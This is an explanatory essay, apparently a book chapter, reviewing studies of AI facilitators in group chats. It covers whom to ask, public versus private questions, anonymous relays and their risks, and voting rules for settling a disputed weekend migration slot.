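Researchers wrote the instructions for the facilitators described so far. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own. The model read conversations in which groups of three discussed a policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity with an AI facilitator present, along with comments the participants made afterwards. It drew up rules from this material and revised them over 30 rounds, while a second language model judged whether each new version led to better interventions than the last. The final system, GUIDE, has 53 rules.

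Several of them concern whom to ask and how. GUIDE should ask one focused question at a time and avoid addressing several people at once. To draw in a quiet member, it should ask them by name to react to a specific point from someone more active. If messages are arriving quickly, it should usually wait. In Ruth's channel, it might write, "Lena, Omar says that his customers would notice an outage on Saturday afternoon. How would the morning suit you?" That is easier to answer than "Lena, we haven't heard from you."

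Liu and colleagues compared GUIDE with the instructions that researchers had written for the original facilitators, using conversations that GUIDE had not learned from. Among decided cases, the second model rated GUIDE better in 61% to 65% of those where GUIDE relied on its rules about addressing people, and in 74% to 84% of those where it relied on its rules about staying silent or waiting. By this measure, much of GUIDE's advantage came from its rules about when not to ask.

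Liu and colleagues then tried GUIDE with 154 new groups. It took 25% fewer turns than the original facilitators had taken with 144 earlier groups. Participants reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking, but they did not feel significantly more heard. Something other than GUIDE's rules could explain these differences, because the two studies involved different people, the researchers did not randomly assign groups to facilitators, and the new participants expected less of AI facilitators from the start.

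Liu and colleagues also describe GUIDE's groups as fairer, because members of the same group gave more similar ratings of how safe, heard and comfortable they felt. Similar ratings show that members had a similar experience, but not that they had equal influence, since three people could all feel comfortable while one of them made every decision.

Asking fewer questions may also have led to more mistakes. In the negotiation, 12 of 138 deals with GUIDE divided up less money than was available, compared with 3 of 130 before. These numbers are small, and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Still, a question such as "Do these shares add up to ten dollars?" would have caught the mistake.

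### Groups with a real superior

We can learn little about rank from these experiments, because the participants were strangers recruited online. Alsobay and colleagues named them after colours, while Parisi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues gave them animal names. Córdova and colleagues used groups of three strangers with no difference in rank. The nearest thing to a hierarchy was Liu and colleagues' negotiation game, in which some players had a stronger bargaining position, but a ten-minute advantage doesn't create the fear people can have of contradicting their boss.

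Colour and animal names hide titles and social categories, so if expectation states theory is right, these groups probably started out more equal than Ruth's channel. Nudging a stranger called Goose to speak among equals may be much easier than getting Sam to speak in front of the director.

Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), in *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, studied ten groups of three, each with one experienced doctor and two students or less experienced doctors. The juniors confirmed that they saw the senior doctor as a superior. Each group had three ten-minute discussions about AI in medicine, with a robot 28 centimetres tall on the table.

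In one discussion, the robot did nothing. In another, it turned towards whoever was speaking, and once a minute it turned to the person who had spoken least and said, "What do you think?" This is a very simple form of least-heard-first. In a third, the robot did the same for the two juniors but ignored the senior doctor.

The senior doctors dominated in all three conditions. Their speaking time differed significantly across the conditions overall, and the results suggest that they spoke less when the robot ignored them. However, no difference between any two conditions was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the paper's title claims more than its results support. Komura and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion. The robot that treated all three people alike had no detectable effect compared with the one that did nothing.

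With only ten groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The senior doctor nearly always spoke most, so even the robot that treated everyone alike must have directed nearly all its "What do you think?" prompts at the juniors. The main difference between the two active robots was therefore whether they turned towards the senior doctor. If ignoring the senior doctor had an effect, it probably came more from the lack of attention than from extra questions to the juniors. The number of turns didn't change detectably either, which would fit with the senior doctors speaking as often but more briefly.

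A text assistant can also show attention by, for example, answering Ruth's messages at once, thanking her or quoting her in its summaries. Dividing its questions equally may achieve little if it still does these things mainly for her. It could acknowledge everyone's messages in the same way, though nobody has tested this with real colleagues. Ignoring Ruth would be a poor solution, since she has authority over the slot and needs answers.

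The study also gives a small reason to doubt that people always want equal time. When the robot did nothing, the juniors were less satisfied in discussions where speaking time was more even. Komura and colleagues suggest that speaking up without encouragement was stressful, and one participant wrote that the robot made it easier to break a silence. The researchers looked at several such correlations in only ten groups, so this one may be a coincidence, though it seems plausible that a student would sometimes prefer to listen to an experienced doctor.

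### Limiting the burden and following up the answers

Equal-voice rules are useful for open questions about problems the assistant may have missed. They are also useful when several people could answer equally well, because alternating between them spreads both the work and the attention. They don't suit questions that only one person can answer or has the right to settle.

Designers may give too little thought to the work of answering questions. Least-heard-first sends the most questions to those who have written least, and they may have written little because they are busy. If Sam were a contractor in five channels and the quietest person in each, applying the rule separately in every channel would send him the most questions in all five. A sensible limit would be one open prompt per person per thread, with a weekly maximum across all channels. Questions that only Sam can answer should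 not count towards that limit, or the assistant might use up his allowance on open prompts and then be unable to ask him about the backup.

For the migration, a designer could combine the rules as follows:

1. The assistant sends its specific questions to the people who can answer them.
2. Before Ruth picks a slot, it puts one open question to each person who has not yet commented on the weekend. A fixed round decides the order if there is time to ask only some of them.
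3. It accepts "nothing to add" as an answer and does not repeat the question.
4. It passes on every relevant answer to Ruth, with the name of the person who gave it and the reason.
5. If Ruth's choice conflicts with one of the answers, it points out the conflict once before it books anything.

The last two steps are there because the groups in the city experiment mentioned useful facts but didn't use them. Suppose Lena replies that the office will lose power on Saturday, and Ruth writes "Saturday, then" a few minutes later. The assistant should ask, "Lena says the power will be off on Saturday. Can the migration still go ahead?" Ruth may know that the new machines are in another building, so the migration can go ahead as planned. If she missed Lena's message, she can now change the plan.

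## Asking in public or in private

An assistant that passes every answer to Ruth with a name attached assumes nobody minds her reading it. Suppose Sam has moved the backup, so both slots are open, and Ruth, Omar and Sam have written in the channel that Sunday night is fine. Lena looks after a relative on Sunday nights and hasn't told her colleagues. If the assistant asks her in the channel whether Sunday suits her, she can say yes and commit herself in front of everyone, or say no and contradict the director and two colleagues. If she says nothing, the others will probably take it as a yes. If the assistant asks her in a direct message instead, she can say no to the assistant alone.

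A public question has advantages for Lena too. It shows the others that her view counts, and if she has a good idea, they know it was hers. Privacy also has disadvantages for the group. If Lena answers privately and Ruth then switches to Saturday, Omar sees the change but not the reason, so he can't point out a mistake in it. Senior people can use the private channel too. Omar could press for the slot his customers prefer without Lena knowing.

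### Five ways to ask Lena

| Channel | Wording | Who sees her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named, in public | "Lena, would Saturday or Sunday night suit you better?" | Everyone |
| To everyone, in public | "Would either slot cause anyone a problem?" | Everyone |
| Private | "Could you work on Sunday night? I won't pass on your answer unless you agree." | The assistant, then whoever she agrees to |
| Through a colleague | To Omar: "Could you ask Lena which slot suits her?" | Omar, or everyone if he asks in the channel |
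| Anonymised relay | "If Sunday is a problem, I can raise it in the channel without your name." | Everyone, but without her name |

A designer has to decide separately who sees the question, who sees the answer and whether the answer is shown with a name. Experiments on these channels often vary only one or two of these three choices, which limits what we can learn from them about Lena.

### An early comparison of channels

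In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) put 185 online workers into 42 text chats of three to six people. The workers were strangers of equal rank, and each group had 30 minutes to write a slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, a chatbot worked out who had contributed least and sent a message to encourage them.

Four of the six conditions formed a two-by-two design in which the chatbot's message either named the quiet person or addressed everyone, and was either public or private. In a fifth condition, the chatbot privately asked the most active member to bring the quiet person into the conversation. In the control condition, the chatbot made a general remark about the value of balanced participation. Each condition had seven groups.

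Do and colleagues measured participation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and rises towards 1 as one person dominates. They weighted each message by its quality. Participants also rated how embarrassing the messages were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Inequality | Embarrassment |
|---|---|---|
| Public, named | 0.19 | 3.91 |
| Private, named | 0.11 | 3.38 |
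| Public, to everyone | 0.10 | 3.58 |
| Private, to everyone | 0.13 | 3.23 |
| Through a colleague | No clear difference from public, named | 2.93 |
| General remark | 0.15 | 4.12 |

Naming the quiet person in public led to less equal participation than naming them in private or addressing everyone in public. Do and colleagues had expected public naming to work better than a public message to everyone, because it puts more pressure on the person to respond. Participants' comments suggest that it did create pressure, but that some people answered once and then withdrew.

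People found private messages less embarrassing than public ones overall. But they rated the general remark most embarrassing even though it singled nobody out, so the scale probably measured more than exposure. Whether messages were public or private made no detectable difference to the quality of the slogans.

Participants found a request passed on by a colleague less intrusive and less embarrassing than a public message from the chatbot. But some colleagues ignored the request, and one found it strange to be treated as the leader. The method may also work badly in a hierarchy, because the chatbot always chose the most active member. In Lena's channel that would be Ruth, the director, and "Lena, how does Sunday suit you?" is harder to answer honestly when the director asks.

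Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to clarifying questions. First, the named messages told people that they had written too little or too briefly, which is embarrassing in itself. A question like "Which slot suits you?" doesn't criticise anyone, so asking it in public may do less harm. Second, participants had no private way to reply. Even the private messages asked them to share their opinions with the team, so the experiment shows that a discreet invitation can help people speak in public, but not that they are more honest when only the assistant sees the answer.

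### Three seniors and one junior

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) divided 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups of four. To create a difference in power, they randomly made three people in each group seniors and one a junior. The seniors could decide whether the junior received 5,000 won on top of a promised 15,000, although the researchers eventually paid everyone 20,000. Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious one.

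In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument to the majority's view about every eight messages. It didn't ask the junior anything. On seven-point scales, the juniors' satisfaction with the decision process rose from 3.92 without the AI to 4.68 with it, and their satisfaction with the outcome from 4.08 to 4.96. Their sense of psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt to disagree, rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but not by a statistically significant amount. One junior said the AI made them feel less alone in having a different opinion.

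*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups that compared these counterarguments with an anonymised relay. Each group held two discussions, one of them without AI. In the other, half the groups received counterarguments, and in the rest the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had proposed this design in *Amplifying Minority Voices* to let people disagree with a majority without exposing themselves. Only the juniors knew that the relay existed. When a junior sent nothing, the AI wrote its own counterargument, so the seniors couldn't tell which messages came from a person.

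The juniors gave these average ratings:

| Rating by juniors (1 to 7) | No AI | Counterarguments | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe, the opposite of what its designers intended. The seniors' ratings hardly changed. Across the experiment, 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors preferred.

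According to the paper's abstract, the relay also increased the juniors' participation, but they sent about as many messages with it as without it. They typed an average of 709 characters with the relay and 578 without it, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The larger experiment probably includes the 12 groups from the smaller one, so it doesn't confirm the earlier results independently. The juniors' average safety rating with counterarguments is 4.08 in both papers, with the same spread, and some of the quotations are almost identical. If the groups do overlap, the juniors who had the relay must have averaged about 4.83 without AI, so their fall to 3.17 was steeper than the table suggests, though there were only 12 of them.

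### Why rephrasing made juniors feel less safe

The interviews suggest several reasons. Some seniors paid little attention to the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the AI was relaying a junior's message rather than making its own counterargument, the junior watched the group dismiss their idea and could hardly complain without revealing that they had written it.

Juniors also lost control over wording and timing when they used the relay. One said the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Another found it hard to make a point at the right moment because the AI spoke only after every eight messages. Juniors had to follow the discussion while deciding what to say openly and what to send privately, and they reported more time pressure than the seniors.

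The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It also had no condition in which the AI said openly that a message came from a member of the group. Seniors might have taken such a message more seriously, but they would then have known that somebody disagreed with them, and in these groups they could easily have guessed who.

### When only one person could have objected

Lena has the same problem. Suppose the assistant writes, "Someone in this channel would prefer Saturday." Ruth knows that she didn't say this herself. If $w_L$, $w_O$ and $w_S$ are how likely she thinks Lena, Omar and Sam are to have raised the objection, relative to one another, the probability that it was Lena is

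$$P(\text{Lena})=\frac{w_L}{w_L+w_O+w_S}.$$

If nobody has taken a position yet and Ruth has no other clues, all three are equally likely to have objected, so the probability that it was Lena is 33%. But Omar and Sam have already said that Sunday is fine. If Ruth therefore thinks Lena is nine times as likely as either of them to object, the probability is 9/11, or 82%. If she believes them completely, it is 100%, and removing Lena's name does nothing to hide who objected.

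The Korean system avoided this by mixing relayed messages with the AI's own counterarguments. If Ruth thought there was an even chance that the assistant had made up the objection, the 82% would fall to 41%. But this works only for objections the assistant could have invented, and "Sunday night is difficult for family reasons" must have come from a person. Ruth also has to believe that the assistant might be speaking for itself, which makes it easier for her to ignore it. In a real workplace, she would probably know about the relay, because somebody would have to explain it to the people meant to use it.

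It is better to ask early, before anyone has commented. If the assistant privately asks Omar, Sam and Lena which slot they prefer, it can then tell Ruth that one of the three prefers Saturday, and she will have little evidence of who it was. Even this fails if all three prefer Saturday, because reporting the total reveals everyone's answer. Some models' strong privacy scores in Muses-Bench don't solve this problem, because the assistant can withhold Lena's name and Ruth can still identify her from what she has already read.

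Facts are easier than preferences to separate from the people who supply them. If Sam privately warns the assistant that the backup has moved again, the assistant can check the schedule and cite it as the source. It can't do this with Lena's wish to keep Sunday free, which matters only because it is hers.

### A proxy that everyone knows speaks for someone

Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, tested a more open kind of relay, called SecondVoice, with four groups of four students. Each group sat in the same room and wore headsets that showed a virtual character, Bob, at their table. A student who didn't want to raise a point aloud could privately choose whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, then select a topic and confirm one of several proposed points. The system rephrased the point and waited for a pause, and then Bob raised his hand and said it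 without naming the student. Unlike the seniors in the Korean experiment, the students all knew that Bob's points came from people in the room.

Each group also held a discussion using an anonymous text board. Eight of the 16 students said they had used Bob for something they didn't say aloud, while three said this of the board. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.0625$).

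The logs show that five students made 13 points through Bob and three students posted six messages on the board. Four of Bob's 13 points led to related remarks within 20 seconds, and three of these became longer exchanges among several people. Shen and colleagues saw nothing similar after the board posts. Bob spoke aloud and was easier to notice, but the two systems also differed in how students entered their points and how long this took, so the study can't show why his points led to more discussion. A message relayed into Lena's channel would appear in the main conversation, as Bob's points did, but people could scroll past it like a post on the board.

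In 14 interviews, the researchers asked students whether they had worked out who was behind one of Bob's points. Only one student reported doing so, by noticing who wasn't speaking at the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to guess who was behind a point, and there was no boss in the room who had a reason to try.

The proxy also had some of the relay's disadvantages. One student had Bob make a point for them and felt uncomfortable when the others dismissed it. Another worried that someone else could take credit for a good idea. But a third let Bob introduce a point, saw the group take it up and then joined the discussion himself. Lena might also like to see how people react to an idea before she puts her name to it.

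Shen and colleagues also warn that one person could use Bob repeatedly and make a view seem more widely shared than it is. They didn't see this happen. A text assistant could prevent it by saying when two anonymous messages come from the same person, though this would give readers another clue to who wrote them.

### Asking before acting for someone

An assistant may also wrongly decide that Lena needs help. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that checks whether people need help before it intervenes. They studied video meetings with 68 people in 12 groups, seven of which had the agent. The agent measured how long each person spoke and privately asked those who had spoken less than average whether they had felt able to express their ideas, whether other members' behaviour had held them back, and whether they had any feedback for it to pass on anonymously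 to the host.

If someone reported a problem, the agent privately sent the host advice and a chart of speaking times. If the problem was other members' behaviour, it also wrote to the person who had spoken most. In the first five groups with the agent, participants' answers triggered these messages only twice, once because someone had entered the wrong answer. The researchers therefore triggered the messages themselves in two more groups to see how people would react.

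Almost all the quiet participants the researchers interviewed preferred the agent to ask before it acted, even when told to imagine that it could read their feelings perfectly, because they wanted to keep control. But their patience was limited. Of the 17 people who received the questions, 14 answered at least one, 11 answered the first two and seven answered all three. Only one of them sent the host any feedback. An assistant should therefore ask Lena one short question and not expect her to write an explanation.

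The private advice had little effect. Hosts tended to conclude they were already including everyone, and two of the three people who had spoken the most missed all the agent's messages. Houtti and colleagues suspect that criticism from a machine puts little social pressure on people, especially when nobody else can see it. If so, privately telling Ruth to listen to her junior colleagues may achieve less than stating one specific fact about Sunday night.

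The agent also did little to keep complaints anonymous. It told the host that some people hadn't felt comfortable expressing themselves, and it showed this message next to a chart that put the quietest members at the top. In a small group, a host could easily guess who had complained. One participant warned that a boss could use such information against someone they disliked. The experiment couldn't measure this risk, because the researchers picked each host at random and the host had no power over anyone after the meeting.

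### Choosing the channel

These studies support private questions when a public answer would be risky, but none of them tested a clarifying question in a real workplace. The following rule is therefore partly a judgement about which mistakes would do most harm:

1. For a routine fact, ask the person by name in the channel. "Sam, when does the backup run?" gives Sam credit for the answer and lets others correct it.
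2. For an open question that carries little risk, ask everyone in the channel, but don't treat silence as agreement.
3. If an honest answer might contradict a superior, expose a colleague's mistake or reveal something personal, ask privately. Send the same question to everyone affected, before people take sides in public, so that receiving it doesn't mark anyone out.
4. Go through a colleague only if the person has chosen that colleague.
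5. Offer an anonymous relay only if several people could plausibly have written the message. Say that it comes from a member of the group, and let the author approve the wording.

Lena should know what will happen to her answer before she gives it. The assistant could write: "Could you work on Sunday night? I can tell Ruth your answer, with or without the reason, or keep it to myself. Administrators may be able to read this chat." If she doesn't say what the assistant may share, it should share nothing.

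The assistant can't stop Ruth from giving Lena worse shifts afterwards, so it shouldn't promise that Lena can speak safely. If Ruth has an 82% chance of guessing who objected, passing on the objection without Lena's name removes less than a fifth of the risk of speaking openly. The assistant should tell Lena, "Ruth would probably guess that this came from you." If Lena fears retaliation, the assistant can look for a written limit on weekend work to raise without mentioning her, or suggest someone outside the channel who handles such complaints.

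The others also need to know, perhaps from a standing notice, that the assistant sometimes asks people privately and shares only what they allow. When a private answer affects the choice, the group should at least learn how. Calendars do something similar when they show that a person is busy but not why. With Lena's permission, the assistant could write, "Lena isn't available on Sunday night, but all four of you can do Saturday morning."

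If Lena doesn't want it to say even that, the assistant shouldn't invent another reason for Saturday or quietly steer the group towards it. It should tell her that Ruth may now choose Sunday, so she can reconsider before the booking.

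## Who settles an ambiguity when some have more to lose

Suppose Lena lets the assistant tell Ruth that Sunday night would be hard for Lena. Ruth's message said only "the weekend", so someone still has to pick the slot. It is easy to confuse what Ruth meant with whether the group should act on it once everyone knows how it would affect Lena.

### What the speaker meant

Ruth has the best claim to say what she meant. If she had Sunday night in mind, the other three can't change that by voting. But her answer only establishes what she meant when she wrote the message. She may have meant Sunday without knowing about Lena's commitments, and she might choose differently now.

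This claim comes from having written the words, not from rank. If Sam had written "let's do it at the weekend", the assistant should ask him what he meant, even though he can't choose the date.

The speaker's claim is weaker when the words record an agreement. Suppose all four had agreed on "the weekend" last week, and Lena said yes because she took it to mean Saturday. Ruth's reading is then no better than Lena's. In the English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer and a seller had agreed on cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name made the voyage, one leaving in October and one in December, and each side meant a different one. The court found for the buyer, who had refused the December cargo. Lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the two sides had never agreed on the same thing. An assistant in this position should tell the group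 that they haven't agreed on a slot yet.

### One weekend, five rules

Suppose the backup no longer matters. Sunday night is better than Saturday by 1 for Ruth, 2 for Omar and 1 for Sam, while Saturday is better by 10 for Lena. For now, assume everyone reports these numbers honestly and uses the same scale. Choosing Saturday then leaves Ruth, Omar and Sam worse off by 4 in total, while choosing Sunday leaves Lena worse off by 10. The last column of the table shows what happens if Omar claims 12 instead of 2.

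| Rule | How it settles the slot | Honest claims | Omar claims 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ruth picks what suits her | Sunday | Sunday |
| Majority | One vote each | Sunday, 3 to 1 | Sunday, 3 to 1 |
| All-affected principle | Everyone affected has a say, here with equal votes | Sunday, 3 to 1 | Sunday, 3 to 1 |
| Power in proportion to stakes | Votes weighted by what each person stands to lose | Saturday, 10 to 4 | Sunday, 14 to 10 |
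| Smallest maximum loss | Avoid the largest loss to any one person | Saturday (largest loss 2, not 10) | Sunday (largest loss 10, not 12) |

The best argument for letting the person in authority settle the ambiguity is that Ruth answers for the result and can end the discussion. But she can then avoid a loss of 1 for herself by imposing a loss of 10 on Lena, and the rule gives her no reason to find out that she is doing so.

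Majority rule treats the four as equals. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* bases a decision method on giving each person's opinion equal weight, which it describes as a widely accepted definition of democracy among political theorists. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. But a vote records only which slot a person prefers, so Ruth's vote cancels Lena's even though Lena's stake is 10 and Ruth's is 1.

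A majority may also vote on something it has no right to decide. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that an ideal democracy could extend the vote to anyone but would still have to limit what people vote on. If Lena's contract lets her refuse Sunday work, three colleagues can't take that right away by outvoting her.

### Giving a say to everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. The principle appeals to people's wish for a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives (Warren, 2017, *The All Affected Interests Principle*). A vote in the channel leaves out Omar's customers and the relative Lena looks after, although the choice of slot affects them.

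Deciding whom to include is difficult. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* that who is affected depends on what the group decides, but the group can't decide until it knows who belongs to it. He therefore concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Fung and Gray (2024) explain in *The All-Affected Principle* that, for governments, this would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

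*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but treats it as a reason to doubt the principle. People wanted a way to draw the boundary around a group, and a principle that includes nearly everybody can't do that.

Giving everyone affected an equal vote could also make Lena's position worse. If 20 customers each slightly preferred Sunday, she would lose 23 to 1. The same critique notes that if a person's right to take part rests on their interests, it isn't obvious why everyone should have an equal right.

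In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin himself writes that the principle determines only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, and that other principles must determine which matters those are. An assistant can use it to list the people to hear from without giving each of them a vote on the slot.

### Power in proportion to stakes

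Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes. They define a person's stake as how differently the options affect that person's interests, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone a stake. They argue that equal votes show equal respect only when stakes are roughly equal, because otherwise people with little to lose can impose a great loss on someone else.

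*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who wants it, and very slightly to the other two, who don't. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by 2 to 1, and everyone loses the vote they care about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass.

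Brighouse and Fleurbaey also give a formal result. For two options $x$ and $y$, they set the weight of person $i$'s vote at

$$w_i(x,y)=\bigl|f(I_i(x))-f(I_i(y))\bigr|.$$

Here $I_i(x)$ measures how well option $x$ serves that person's interests, and $f$ can give extra weight to losses that fall on people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, $x$ beats $y$ exactly when

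$$\sum_i f(I_i(x))>\sum_i f(I_i(y)).$$

This is because the votes for $x$ add up to what its supporters would gain, and the votes against it add up to what its opponents would lose. Counting votes this way also prevents the cycles that can occur under majority rule, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

If $f$ is the square root, for example, someone who falls from 4 to 0 gets a weight of 2, while someone who falls from 9 to 4 gets a weight of 1 despite losing more. Angell and Huseby object that a person's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects them, so that a slightly worse-off person with little at stake can't outweigh someone whose life plans depend on the result. They also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's approach would give two equally well-off people the same weight even if the decision affected one of them far more, but the formula gives the more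 affected person the larger weight.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group still has reason to vote when it knows the stakes, because we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. The assistant might know that Lena has a lot at stake because she will work the shift, but not know which day suits her, so it still has to ask her.

The weights also have to be set separately for each pair of options. Lena has 10 at stake between Sunday and Saturday but may not care whether the work happens on Saturday morning or afternoon. Omar does care, because his customers would notice an outage only in the afternoon. So once the group has chosen Saturday, Omar should have more say than Lena over the time. A morning slot might also remove his objection to Saturday, and finding a time everyone accepts is better than choosing a rule for overruling somebody.

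In a small group, proportional votes can give one person all the power. Lena has 10 of the 14 votes, so the other three can't outvote her even if they vote together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognise that a person's power to change the result often isn't proportional to their voting weight, and they treat their principle as a guideline. In a channel of four, following it will often amount to letting the most affected person decide.

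### Protecting whoever would lose most

Under the smallest-maximum-loss rule, the group compares the largest loss each option would impose on any one person. Nobody loses more than 2 on Saturday, while Lena loses 10 on Sunday, so the group chooses Saturday.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a well-known argument for comparing losses one person at a time. He imagines a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint comparable to the technician's.

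If ten more colleagues each preferred Sunday by 1, this rule and proportional votes would give different answers. Sunday would win the vote by 14 to 10, but Saturday would still have the smallest maximum loss. Whether Saturday is the right choice depends on what the numbers stand for. Ten minor inconveniences shouldn't outweigh Lena having to leave a sick relative alone, but perhaps they should outweigh her missing a concert.

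The rule becomes hard to defend when other people's losses are nearly as large. If Sunday were better for Ruth, Omar and Sam by 9 each, the rule would still select Saturday to spare Lena a loss of 10, even though the other three would lose 27 in total. It also gives great power to anyone whose loss is treated as unlimited. Each required attendee has this power in the meeting task that Yang and colleagues designed, since one person's absence rules out a time. That makes sense for someone who cannot attend, but someone who would merely rather not attend could claim to be unable to.

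### How an exaggerated claim changes the result

Suppose Omar claims 12 instead of 2. Sunday then wins 14 to 10 under proportional votes, although nobody's real interests have changed. A claim of 9 would have been enough, but he would have to claim at least 11 to change the result under the smallest-maximum-loss rule. Ruth, Omar and Sam could also share the exaggeration by claiming 4 each. Sunday would then win 12 to 10 under proportional votes, but the result under the smallest-maximum-loss rule would stay the same.

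The assistant can't tell from the number whether Omar is exaggerating. If 20 customers would each lose 0.5 on Saturday, he could honestly report 12 by adding their losses to his own. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think people who can't represent themselves should have trustees, and Omar is a natural trustee for his customers. But he also has an interest in making their losses sound large.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) model this problem formally in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. A machine acts for several people whose preferences it has to learn, and it tries to maximise some combination of their payoffs. That combination could be the sum, which corresponds to proportional votes, or the payoff of the person who ends up worst off, which is closely related to the smallest-maximum-loss rule. But each person wants the machine to maximise their own payoff, and so may have a reason to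 mislead it.

They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about "straightforward" methods, in which everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. When people care mainly about what the machine will do for them, such a method must either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person choose, unless it uses chance.

With only two options, Saturday and Sunday, no one can gain in a plain vote by choosing the slot they like less. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that the same is true of weighted votes when the weights are fixed. But if people report their own weights, they can gain by exaggerating. If the assistant accepts any claim up to 12, each person's best strategy is to claim 12 for their preferred slot. Everyone then has the same weight, so the proportional rule becomes a majority vote and Sunday wins by 36 to 12.

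Adding a third slot, such as Friday night, lets people vote tactically even in a plain vote. Someone whose favourite has no chance might vote for their second choice to stop their last choice from winning.

Averages invite exaggeration too. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) gives the example of a voter who wants to split a budget 60 to 40 between two projects but asks for 100 to 0, in order to pull the average towards 60. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, work out how far such a person should go when a machine learns from everyone's combined behaviour. In the simplest case, if $n$ people report numbers and the machine uses the average, a person who wants the result to be $t$ should report

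$$r_i=n\,t-\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

Suppose the assistant averages the four people's views on how many days' notice to give customers. Ruth and Sam say 1, Lena says 2 and Omar wants 4. If Omar is honest, the average is 2. If he says 12, the average is 4, which is what he wanted.

Omar needs to know what the others said to exaggerate precisely. In Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues' simulations of two people on a small grid, honesty was the best strategy when the two wanted similar things, but a misleading demonstration worked better when they wanted different things. An assistant can make precise exaggeration harder by collecting everyone's answers before showing them to anyone, though people can still claim the maximum.

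Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a real example. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to mix racist remarks into its conversation by sending it extreme messages, and a very large number of them. In a work channel, Omar could likewise overstate his objection or repeat it five times. The assistant should count repeated messages about the same loss as one.

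### Making exaggeration expensive

One remedy is to give everyone a fixed number of points to spend over several decisions. If Omar has 20 points for the next eight decisions and spends 12 on the migration, he has only 8 left. Getting his way on the migration is worth 2 to him, but spending the points now might lose him a later decision worth 10, so he would do better to save them.

Quadratic voting makes large claims even more expensive, because casting $v$ votes on an issue costs $v^2$ credits. To win Sunday on his own, Omar would have to cast 9 votes instead of 2, which would cost 81 credits instead of 4. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) gives each person the same number of credits for all issues, so that personal wealth can't buy influence. The method is weaker when people exaggerate together. Sunday's three supporters could beat Lena's 10 votes by casting 4,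 4 and 3, for a combined 41 credits.

In a simpler method, people only say which options they approve of. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives each voter an equal amount of virtual money, and only people who approve of a winning option pay for it. If each decision costs 1 unit, four people making eight decisions get 2 units each. If Saturday wins and only Lena approved of it, she pays the whole unit, half her budget. If Sunday wins and the other three approved of it, they pay a third of a unit each. This gives everyone roughly equal influence over time, but Lena can't show that this weekend matters to her ten times as much as another.

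Budgets can also be unfair to people who are often badly affected. If Lena's caring duties clashed with six of the next eight decisions, she would run out of points, while Omar might have a serious problem with only one. The philosophers Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca defend equal budgets because they worry that giving more votes overall to people with more interests at stake would turn material wealth into political power. Angell and Huseby reply that the point of a vote is to give people control over their own lives, so a person's weight on one decision shouldn't depend on how many other decisions affect them.

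In Ruth's channel, having no budget means Lena gets protection each time she needs it. But Ruth, as a director, has a stake in almost everything the team does, so weighting each decision separately could also give her more total power than anyone else.

Another remedy is to ask for reasons that someone can check. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) study a decision-maker choosing between a new policy and the status quo. The decision-maker can't pay people to be honest but can check their claims at a cost. The best method they find lets people either say only whether they favour the policy or make a specific claim about their situation. Specific claims get more weight, and the decision-maker checks a claim whenever it is decisive.

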